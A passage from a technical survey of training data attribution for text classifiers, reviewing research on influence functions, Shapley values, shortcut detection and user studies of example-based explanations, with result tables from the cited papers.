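They also ran a removal test in reverse, training BERT only on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences with the highest scores. With 2% of the data, the sentences with the highest FreeShap scores raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points over a classifier with no training sentences, compared with 2.7 points for the influence function. A random 2% did as well as FreeShap, at 19.7 points. With 10%, the gains were 22.2 points for FreeShap, 7.5 for the influence function and 15.3 for random selection. Random selection did worse with more data, which suggests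 that the figures are noisy. Still, the influence function did poorly enough to show that the examples with the largest estimated effects on a trained classifier can be bad for training one.

### Whether a review keeps its sign

A list of supporting and opposing examples is useful only if their signs are reasonably stable. Wang and colleagues tested sign stability on SST-2, as described earlier, and also on Rotten Tomatoes and smaller training sets. The table shows how many of the 50 examples changed sign across the five training sets.

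| Size of training set | SST-2: leave-one-out | SST-2: Shapley | Rotten Tomatoes: leave-one-out | Rotten Tomatoes: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86% | 30% | 98% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 50% | 100% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 46% | 100% | 44% |

If each sign were a coin toss, all five would agree one time in sixteen, so about 94% of the examples would be inconsistent. Most of the leave-one-out figures are close to 94%. For these training sets, the sign of an example's leave-one-out effect on accuracy was almost useless for predicting whether the example would help in another sample of the same kind of data.

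The Shapley value did better than leave-one-out in five of the six comparisons, all except SST-2 with 1,000 examples. One possible reason for the exception is that Wang and colleagues' definition counts an effect of exactly zero as helpful. Removing one example often leaves every test prediction unchanged, and an example with no measurable effect in any of the five sets would look perfectly consistent. If this is the explanation, the 38% figure is not evidence in favour of leave-one-out.

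The share of inconsistent Shapley signs on Rotten Tomatoes also rose from 18% to 44% as the training sets grew. Most sentiment classifiers are trained on far more than 2,000 sentences, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

Some of the unstable cases are sentences with mixed sentiment. One, labeled positive, describes a film that won't suit everyone but "gives you something to chew on". It was harmful to accuracy in all five training sets according to its Shapley value, but helpful in three and harmful in two according to its leave-one-out effect.

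### Are influence estimates fragile?

The results so far mix two problems: an example's true effect may be unstable, and the estimate of that effect may be wrong. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) investigated the second by comparing estimates with the results of retraining, for image classifiers and for models trained on Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers.

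The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the network and how it was trained. On the Iris dataset, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters but 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network. It also varied between test images for the same network, from 0.38 to 0.92 in one experiment.

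For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues also doubted the retraining results here. When they trained the original network for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Such a change can easily hide the effect of removing one image, so a low correlation doesn't show whether the estimate or the retraining result is wrong. They recommended measuring the effect of groups of images instead.

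Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They blame the method of validation for much of the apparent fragility:

- Spearman correlation considers only the order of the effects. In two of their experiments it was about 0.85, but the estimates matched the true effects in one and were far off in the other.
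- To save time, both groups retrained from the finished network instead of from scratch. On the digit data, the loss jumped sharply during this retraining, which suggests that the network left the region where the estimate applies.

The reply weakens the claim about small networks more than the claim about large ones. Epifano and colleagues also calculated influence through the last layer alone and retrained only that layer, which avoids most of the non-convexity that could make depth a problem. On larger networks, they too saw the correlation fall sharply. They argue that, without a valid test, there is no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That is fair, but a user who is shown a list of "influential" reviews needs some evidence that the list is accurate.

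Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, 2023) tested whether the chosen examples cause the prediction, using BERT and SST-2. They continued training from a saved checkpoint, once as usual and once with slightly less weight on a single training sentence. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers, so training noise could not explain any difference. They did this for 32 training sentences at a time, measured the change in loss on 16 test sentences, and repeated the experiment 25 times with other sentences.

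The influence scores predicted the changes well after a few training steps, but the correlation then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. According to their analysis, this happens because the two runs drift apart. A small difference in the parameters changes the next gradient, which makes the next difference larger. In their experiments, the gap grew exponentially with the total size of the steps taken, whereas the influence formula assumes that it stays proportional to the original change in weight. They found ways around four other assumptions behind influence functions, including convexity, but not around this one.

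They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a short period of further training, and that researchers should stop judging the scores by retraining from scratch. They also show that the scores are useful for this narrower purpose. When BERT misclassified a sentence, they relabelled the 50 strongest supporting examples and trained the model on them for at most 50 steps. This corrected the errors far more reliably than doing the same with random examples that had the same label.

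By contrast, influence scores did predict the effect of retraining BERT in the removal test by Han and colleagues, probably because of the test's scale. It removed 1,000 sentences and averaged the results over 50 predictions and five seeds. The drift caused by any one sentence is erratic and should mostly cancel out in such an average, while a shared tendency to support the prediction adds up.

### Testing scores on random halves of the data

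The linear datamodelling score, now the standard measure of accuracy for training data attribution, uses groups of training examples for the same reason. A researcher draws a few hundred random subsets of the training data, each usually half the full set, and retrains the classifier on each subset. For each test sentence, the researcher predicts each retrained classifier's output by adding up the scores that the attribution method gave the examples in its subset. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over the test sentences.

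There are six ways to choose two of the four reviews. The predictions in the table are sums of the influence estimates, with the signs reversed so that supporting reviews add to the total.

| Training set | Predicted by influence estimates | Actual score of "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.298 | 0.667 |
| A, C (or B, C) | 0.165 | 0.500 |
| A, D (or B, D) | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| C, D | −0.099 | −0.200 |

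The order is the same in both columns, so the influence estimates get a perfect score of 1, even though each understates the true effect. The gradient dot product also gets 1, although it gives C no effect. A high score therefore shows that a method can predict which large groups of examples favour a prediction, but not necessarily that its scores for individual examples are right.

Training noise distorts this measure too. Vary and colleagues show that the distortion depends on λ, the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance from the choice of subset. If a researcher averages R runs per subset, the measured correlation is

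measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The ratio λ was 0.19 for BERT on question answering, so five runs per subset give 98% of the true correlation. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, and five runs give only 77%. An attribution method can therefore look worse on images purely because the retraining results are noisier. Vary and colleagues remove this distortion by training at least twice on each subset, estimating the noise from the disagreement between runs, and subtracting its share of the variance. With this correction, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run results using between a fifth and a half as many retrainings. The formula above is for ordinary correlation, which they convert to Spearman correlation.

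Even the better methods are far from perfect on this measure. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 on Wikipedia text with EK-FAC scores from ten GPT-2 models, but they didn't test a sentiment classifier.

### What "caused" can mean for one example

The same figures give a rough idea of how hard it would be to verify one example's effect. Suppose the effects of the 50,000 training examples in the question-answering task simply add up. The variance from choosing a random half is then about 12,500 times the square of a typical example's effect. The noise variance is 0.19 times as large, so the noise in one run is about 50 times as large as the effect. To reduce the noise to the size of the effect, a researcher would have to average almost 5,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

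In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found some pairs of training and test examples where the influence is larger than the noise from initialisation and batch order. Such pairs are rare, and they advise trusting attribution only in those cases. A program could follow this advice by scoring each training review with several separately trained classifiers and showing only the reviews whose effect is consistent.

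Averaging over training runs can hide a review's effect. Suppose that without a certain review, every run gives a sentence a 60% probability of being positive, and with it, half the runs give 90% and the other half 30%. The average is 60% in both cases, but with the review, the prediction depends on chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how training data affects the whole distribution of outputs over possible runs, and they identify examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. They also show, without assuming convexity, that influence functions are a limiting case of this framework. On this view, an influence score is better understood as describing the many classifiers that training could produce, rather than the one the user is questioning.

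A developer usually can't confirm that a single training sentence caused the prediction for "This could have been a brilliant film". But a few dozen training runs can test whether most classifiers trained in this way would label it negative without a particular group of 300 sentences. An explanation that shows five of the 300 should present them as samples from that group, since a classifier trained without those five might still make the same prediction.

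## Can examples show which words and shortcuts the model relies on?

Suppose a classifier labels "A brilliant war film" positive, and the explanation lists three supporting reviews, all positive: "A brilliant war drama", "Brilliant, brutal war story" and "Another brilliant war epic". Each contains the word "brilliant", concerns war and is four words long. Any of these properties could have made the reviews influential, as could something a reader would hardly notice, such as the missing verb.

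A developer needs to know which property mattered. Relying on "brilliant" is sensible, but a classifier that treats war films or very short reviews as positive has learned a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label without being a good reason for it. Such a classifier will probably get "A tedious war film" wrong. The influence score can't show which property mattered because it is a single number for the whole review. A long review of a brilliant comedy would help separate the properties, but the list may not include one.

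### Do the examples agree with highlighted words?

Comparing the examples with word highlighting can narrow down the possibilities. Han and colleagues scored each word of a test sentence using its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. They multiplied the embedding by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and kept the sign of the result, which shows whether the word supports or opposes the prediction.

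Among SST-2 training sentences that had the predicted label and shared a word with the test sentence, those that contained its most supportive word generally had more influence than those that contained a word with a middling or strongly opposing score.

In a second experiment, they deleted one word from the test sentence, recalculated the influence of all 10,000 training sentences, and checked how many of the ten most influential (the top 0.1%) stayed the same. They also did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

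| Word deleted from the input | Top 0.1% unchanged, film reviews | Top 0.1% unchanged, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

For film reviews, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list of influential examples most, as expected if highlighting and influential examples agree. For inference, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list most, although this should only make the classifier more confident in the same answer. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods are consistent for sentiment but can give very different explanations for inference.

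The agreement on sentiment is fairly loose. Removing the most supportive word left between six and seven of the top ten examples in place, so most of the list didn't depend on that word. Some of these examples may be unusual sentences that rank highly for almost any input. Both methods also use gradients from the same network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

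### Measuring a suspected shortcut

A developer who already suspects a shortcut can check whether it is common among the influential examples. Han and colleagues tried this on natural language inference, where classifiers tend to predict that a second sentence follows from the first if all its words also occur in the first. For example, "The lawyer near the actor slept" contains every word of "The actor slept" but doesn't imply it.

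For each test pair, they compared the influence of every training pair with its word overlap, and fitted a curve:

overlap ≈ a · influence² + b · influence + c

If *a* is clearly above zero, overlap is more common among strongly supporting and strongly opposing examples than among those with little influence. If *a* is close to zero, the feature seems irrelevant.

On a test set built to have complete overlap, the overlap coefficient a averaged 0.0033, whether or not the classifier answered "follows". On 50 ordinary pairs, it was 0.00065. The researchers then added "not" to the second sentence of pairs where the answer had been "follows". The overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as competition between the overlap and negation shortcuts.

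They didn't test the measure on sentiment, where the squared term may be less suitable. If an actor's name occurs only in positive training reviews, those reviews will mostly support a positive prediction for a new review containing the name. The linear coefficient b would then capture much of this one-sided pattern.

Han and colleagues caution that finding a feature in the most influential examples is "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the classifier used it. In the war-film example, the topic could be common among the influential reviews only because "brilliant" is common in reviews of war films.

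Even "necessary" may be too strong when the influence scores are only estimates. The researchers who ran the 2021 removal test also looked at inference pairs that a BERT classifier had wrongly labelled "follows", presumably because of word overlap. They measured the average overlap in the top-ranked training example:

| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 |
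| Gradient dot product | 0.43 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 |
| RelatIF | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean or cosine | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours in a model not trained on the task | 0.38 to 0.39 |

The influence function did barely better than chance, so a developer who relied on it would probably have missed the shortcut. Dividing out the length of the gradients helped a lot. The last row suggests that neighbours revealed the overlap because the classifier had learned to represent it, since neighbours from the other model didn't reveal it. But a classifier can represent a feature without using it for its output.

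Changing the feature and observing the output is a more direct test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this in several steps:

1. A language model proposes patterns and writes each as a small true-or-false test that a program can run on any text.
2. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. It looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still outputs the associated label unusually often.
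4. For the patterns that pass, a language model edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning, and the program measures how far the probability of the associated label falls.

On inference, this confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pretrained differently. On SST-2 and IMDb, it confirmed none. A pattern can therefore predict the sentiment label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. The result covers only the patterns that the language model proposed, so sentiment classifiers may still use other shortcuts.

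### Splitting an influence score into words

Another approach is to divide a training example's influence among its words. This is easy for the four-review classifier because each weight belongs to one word. Review D, "funny, dull", opposes the positive prediction for the test review "funny", and the influence function estimates that removing D would raise the score by 14/121. D's gradient is 7/11 for each word, so the estimate has two parts:

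- Through "funny": 3/11 × 7/11 = 21/121 = +0.174
- Through "dull": −1/11 × 7/11 = −7/121 = −0.058

D opposes the prediction through "funny" but slightly supports it through "dull", as C does.

In BERT, most parameters process every word, but the embedding layer stores a separate vector for each. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, apply TracIn to this layer alone. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of any word it doesn't contain, so only words that occur in both texts contribute:

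score(z) = sum over shared words w of g_w(test) · g_w(z)

Here g_w is the gradient for the embedding of w, and the full method sums the scores over several checkpoints. In one case, a training comment labelled "non-toxic" counted against the toxic label for two test comments. For a comment that called someone lazy, "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of the total score of −9.2. For a comment that told people to end their lives, "end" accounted for −3.12 of −3.45. So one training example can affect different predictions through different words.

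The score also reflects context, because the gradient passes through all the higher layers before it reaches the embeddings. In an inference test, the contribution of "not" was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", which had the same label. It was −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence containing "not only".

These scores also did better in removal tests. On toxic comments, removing 10 to 100 of the top supporting examples lowered the predicted probability by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for TracIn on the last layer. Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to large last-layer scores that mostly cancel out between examples. They tested toxicity, news topics and inference, but not sentiment.

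The restriction to shared words can make the explanation misleading. "This could have been a brilliant film" and "It should have been a great thriller" share only "have", "been" and "a", plus the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of every text. The method can't show that "great" in one sentence matters for "brilliant" in the other, so it would have to attribute any such connection to the shared words or the markers.

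### One sentence followed back to its training reviews

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) connects the two kinds of explanation by tracing an input word's importance back to the training sentences that made it important. One of its examples is an SST sentence that the classifier wrongly labelled positive. The sentence begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and then advises lowering one's expectations.

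1. The program calculates how sensitive the probability of "positive" is to each word's embedding. The highest score goes to "best".
2. It applies the influence function to this score instead of the loss. In the usual formula, the gradient of the score for "best" replaces the gradient of the test loss.
3. It ranks the training sentences by their effect on the score. The top five include "another best of the year selection" and "one of the greatest films i've ever seen".
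4. In each of these sentences, it replaces one word at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recalculates the influence. The size of the change is that word's share.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the classifier can't fully distinguish "best" as praise from the neutral "best" in "the best way". It may instead have learned that the whole phrase "best way" is favourable. Two of the five listed training sentences contain that phrase. One calls a comedy silly "in the best way", and the other offers "the best way to describe" a film. Replacing one word at a time doesn't show which explanation is right, because replacing "best" also breaks up the phrase.

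The lists can still show differences between models. For the test sentence "i loved it!", the top five training examples for an older network included "an ideal love story", where "love" names a kind of story, but BERT's top five did not.

To test the method, Meng and colleagues used it to choose words in training reviews, replaced these with synonyms and retrained BERT. With one altered training review for each IMDb test review, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.1%. With ten, it fell to 2.1%. The training and test sets each had 25,000 reviews, so even one alteration per test review could affect much of the training set. The researchers also give no results for random synonym changes. The test is therefore better evidence that many coordinated changes can ruin a classifier than that the word scores are right for any one sentence.

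### From words to phrases

Phrases are often a better unit, especially when a review praises one thing and criticises another. In *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) hide a phrase in the test review and measure how the gradient changes. They do the same for a phrase in each training review, then multiply the two changes to get a score. A high score indicates that the two phrases affect the classifier in similar ways.

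The classifiers judged one aspect of a review at a time. In one restaurant review, a customer wrote that "food has always been good but service really suffers" when the place was crowded, and the label for food was positive. The phrase method's top training example was a review in which "the food was mediocre but the service was pretty good", with a positive label for service. The marked phrases show that the praise for food in the first review corresponds to the praise for service in the second. Without them, a user might think the two reviews were connected by food.

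On one of the two datasets, 78.0% of the phrase method's top ten examples had the predicted label, compared with 38.2% for the version that used whole reviews. The figure was 8.6% when the program hid a phrase only in the training review, so the result depends heavily on the details of the method. The researchers also measured how similar the phrases were in the model's representation. Similar examples tend to score well on both measures, so a neighbour search could do well without finding any causes of the prediction. Removal tests were inconclusive.

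The method also requires locating the relevant phrases. Zhang and colleagues did this with a question-answering model, which gave exactly the right phrase in about 70% of a sample of 100, and used simple rules where the model failed. They left out test reviews with wrongly marked phrases, so the results may be worse in ordinary use.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

A developer with no particular shortcut in mind can look for words that recur across the influential examples. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues tried this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), using IMDb reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". They count the rating as a shortcut because the classifier is supposed to judge the prose.

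They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained ratings. Replacing each rating with 10 minus the rating changed 34% of the predictions, so the classifier used these numbers. Ravuru and Srivastava found no shortcuts in use on IMDb, perhaps because only some reviews contain ratings or because their language model didn't propose ratings as a shortcut.

For each test review, the program took the most strongly supporting 10% and the most strongly opposing 10% of the training examples, found the highest-scoring word in each example, and listed the five most frequent of these words. An alternative version trained a small word-count classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential, and listed the words with the largest weights. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared in the list.

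| Method | Test reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Highlighting in the test review | 64% or 78% |
| RelatIF examples, all words counted equally | 0% |
| RelatIF examples with highlighting | 98% or 78% |
| Nearest neighbours with highlighting | 84% or 53% |
| Nearest neighbours with the word-count classifier | 99% |
| RelatIF examples with the word-count classifier | 48% |

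Rows with two figures give results for two ways of calculating the highlighting. Some combinations beat ordinary highlighting, but others did worse, and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. The 0% result is also a weak comparison, because very common words will top any list that counts all words equally.

Hate-speech detection is a more realistic case, because the researchers didn't know what they would find. They read the influential training tweets for misclassified inputs and noticed nothing unusual. They then scored the words in those tweets, and "@", "!" and "you" were among those that stood out. Hiding each of these in the inputs changed 10.5%, 7.6% and 13.6% of predictions respectively, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

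The search depends on having test texts that expose the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach.

### Planted rules and shortcuts

Researchers can rarely be sure what a classifier has learned from real data, but they can plant a pattern themselves and check whether the explanations reveal it.

Nematov and colleagues planted three rules in a set of text messages labelled "spam" or "not spam". Each rule assigned a label to messages that met a condition, but about a fifth of those messages broke the rule. After training, the classifier labelled between 83% and 92% of the relevant test messages correctly. The table shows what share of the supporting examples in the explanations followed the rule.

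| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence function | RelatIF | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Messages under 30 characters with a question mark are spam | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These figures measure how much of the list was relevant, not how many of the planted messages the method found. AIDE had an advantage because its "support" cell admits only examples with the predicted label, and because it favours examples close to the input. A nearest-neighbour search would probably also find French messages for a French input, but the study didn't include such a search.

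When a list is full of examples that follow a rule, the reader still has to work out what the rule is. It is easy to see that ten messages are in French, but much harder to notice that ten messages are all under 30 characters and contain a question mark, and to rule out everything else they share.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this step with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns in IMDb training reviews so that these words indicated the label. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews with each of three kinds of explanation, and could also try out new inputs.

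| Explanation | Planted words identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighting in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training examples with highlighting | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only training examples gave up early. RelatIF probably wasn't the problem, even though it did badly in the spam test, because the most successful explanation also used it. The examples probably contained the evidence, but the students failed to find it in long reviews. With nine people and different planted words in different tasks, the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance, but the failure of plain examples is less likely to be.

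A model can also learn a shortcut from very few training reviews. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, put one actor's name in positive IMDb training reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts. The names appeared in about 75 training reviews, or 0.3% of the total.

The classifier labelled 84.1% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54.3% when the reviews instead named the actor associated with negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when they named the actor associated with positive reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the classifier got every such review wrong. In a test with a frequency of 0.1% per name, a name that appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

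Eshuijs and colleagues trace the shortcut to words in the input and to a few components in the network's later layers, but not to the training reviews. Their dataset would be good for testing example-based explanations, because the researchers know which reviews created the shortcut. A good method should rank those reviews highly whenever the name determines the prediction.

Training examples are especially useful when the shortcut is missing from the input, because highlighting can't mark a missing word, even if its absence caused the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar test with images. The researchers added a small patch to training photographs of sheep, and the classifier came to rely on it. Highlighting a misclassified test image was not enough to identify the problem, but the most influential training images showed sheep with the patch. The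 more training photographs contained the patch, the more weight the paper's method gave to its pixels.

A classifier could learn from its training reviews that positive reviews always include a rating. It might then label a favourable review without one "negative", and only the training reviews could show which feature was missing.

### Why "problems" predicts a positive review

A strange association between a word and a label isn't always a shortcut. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied classifiers for Amazon product reviews in which "problems" counted as evidence of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". For car products, "fit" predicted a negative review because people tend to mention fit when something doesn't fit.

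The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which give every word a weight, and each had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of at least 0.90. The researchers took the 200 most positive and 200 most negative words from each classifier and looked for those that would puzzle a person.

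To find puzzling words, the researchers used BART, a language model that can estimate whether one text follows from another, to estimate how likely each word was to convey positive sentiment in reviews of that category. A word was puzzling if it predicted positive reviews but had an estimate below 0.2, or predicted negative reviews but had an estimate above 0.8. They also included words with estimates in between, which seem to convey neither sentiment. They then kept only words whose removal significantly reduced the classifier's performance. The researchers checked BART's estimates on 600 words, each judged by five people, and found a correlation of 0.91 with the human judgements.

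The main study had 300 participants, divided equally among six versions of an interface. Each person saw four puzzling words, judged whether each predicted positive or negative reviews, and decided whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. They also listed situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. One group had no help. The others had one or two of these tools:

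- **Examples:** 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews containing the word, chosen at random.
- **Phrases:** up to five typical phrases for each label, with three reviews for each phrase.
- **Label counts:** a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative.

Without help, participants judged the sentiment correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows where each tool produced a statistically significant improvement.

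| Tools | Sentiment of the word | Sentiment and use as evidence both right | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and label counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and label counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Showing people 50 real reviews, 25 positive and 25 negative, did not significantly help them tell which label a word predicted. It also made the whole task significantly slower, which no other version did. The even split is probably part of the reason the reviews didn't help. "Problems" predicts positive reviews because it occurs more often in them, and people can't see this difference when the interface shows equal numbers of each.

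Participants who saw examples were better at describing how reviewers use the word, but the scoring was lenient. A situation counted as valid if it fit the label the participant chose, even if that label was wrong. With 25 reviews on each side, a person can find support for either label.

With label counts, by contrast, people gave more correct answers but were no better at explaining them. They also didn't find the tool significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. Qu and colleagues warn that people shown only numbers may accept a classifier's behaviour without understanding it. Adding examples or phrases to the counts improved all three ratings, but no version made people more confident in their answers.

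These examples differ from the influential ones in most other studies because the program chose them for containing a given word, so participants already knew what to look for. The classifier was also simple enough for one weight to summarise the effect of "problems". BERT has no such weight, because the effect of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. For "This could have been a brilliant film", label counts for "brilliant" would explain why the classifier leaned towards "positive". Counts for "could have been" would be more useful, but someone has to think of that phrase before a program can count it.

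## Do training examples help people predict and correct the classifier?

Software designers often assume that examples help users. Microsoft's design guidance *Example-based explanations* argues that examples quickly show users how a system reasons, and that users who know this can predict its behaviour and troubleshoot it. It also lists pitfalls, such as using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users and showing too few or too many examples.

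A user who likes an explanation may still be unable to predict the classifier's output, and even accurate predictions may not help them fix its errors. For example, a user might find "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy" a satisfying explanation of the positive label for "This could have been a brilliant film", yet not know how the classifier would label "This should have been a funny film". Researchers therefore measure satisfaction, prediction and correction separately. They ask people to rate an explanation, ask them to guess the classifier's hidden output, or change the training data and check whether an error disappears.

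### An experiment on predicting the output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output. Hase and Bansal tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained. About half the responses were about sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, and the rest were about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

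The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

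Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common for each label, and half the edits changed the output. The classifier labelled about 81% of reviews correctly, so without this balance a participant could have done well by judging the sentiment and ignoring the model. In the forward test, the explained examples also differed from the test inputs, because many explanations reveal the output.

Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time for film reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points. Each response counts once under a type of data and once under a type of test.

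| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for words or features (LIME) | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Words or features that nearly guarantee the output (Anchor) | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Step-by-step edits that lead to the other output | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
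| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income (p = .014) and prototypes on the counterfactual test (p = .032). The 95% confidence interval for the prototype result runs from about 1 to 18 points. Even if no explanation helped, chance alone would produce about one p-value below .05 in 20 comparisons, so this is fairly weak evidence. For film reviews, the prototype gain of 3.68 points (p = .421) could easily be noise.

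The 9.53-point figure combines results for film reviews and income data. Hase and Bansal say that prototypes did well with both, but they don't give a separate figure for counterfactual tests on reviews, which would be the most relevant result for a sentiment classifier.

Practice may also have contributed, because the participants were answering the same questions a second time. Accuracy on the counterfactual test rose with all five kinds of explanation, by about 6 points on average. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but a group that answered twice without explanations would have been a better comparison.

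Prototypes did not help participants on the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. If this is why the prototypes didn't help, showing a few examples next to a prediction may help a user with that prediction without teaching the user how the classifier behaves in general.

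Besides the prototypes, the participants saw the score of the predicted label and up to six words that contributed to the match. The classifier also calculated its output from these prototypes, whereas an influential training review may not resemble the input at all. Lists of influential reviews might therefore be less helpful than prototypes.

### A success and a failure

The classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. A program then swapped some words for related ones, which gave "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Participants had to predict whether the output would change.

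The closest prototype was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important to the match. Both sentences follow a complaint with faint praise, and the edited sentence keeps both marked words, so a reader could reasonably infer that the output would stay positive, as it did. LIME's weights supported the same inference, because "funny" and "moment" had positive weights and the edit kept them. Among participants with either prototypes or LIME, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

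The failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier also labelled positive. It labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After participants saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no kind of explanation raised accuracy above that of the first attempt.

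The prototype for this sentence praised a first-time director, and no words were marked. The other explanations failed too. Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, but the edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed all three words the edit would change, but with weights so small that a reader would expect the changes not to matter.

A single prototype shows what the sentence resembles now, but not how much it could change before another prototype became the closest. Showing the closest negative prototype as well would be useful, but Hase and Bansal didn't test such pairs. They also concede that some of the wording in the edited sentences wouldn't appear in a real review, so participants may find it easier to predict the output for natural edits.

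### What people's ratings can establish

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although it raised accuracy by less than a point. The combined explanation averaged 4.47 and prototypes 4.45.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the classifier's output more accurately when they rated its explanations higher. For reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 would change the chance of a correct answer by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is therefore possible, but ratings alone are not a good basis for choosing an explanation method.

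The user study of AIDE, which sorts examples by effect and label, used only ratings. Nematov and colleagues recruited 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. All agreed that contrast had improved their understanding of the predictions, though the question referred to groups of images, not text.

Their answers about particular cases were less uniform. The table shows the share who agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction.

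| Participants' knowledge of machine learning | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Ambiguous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Intermediate | 87% | 67% | 73% |

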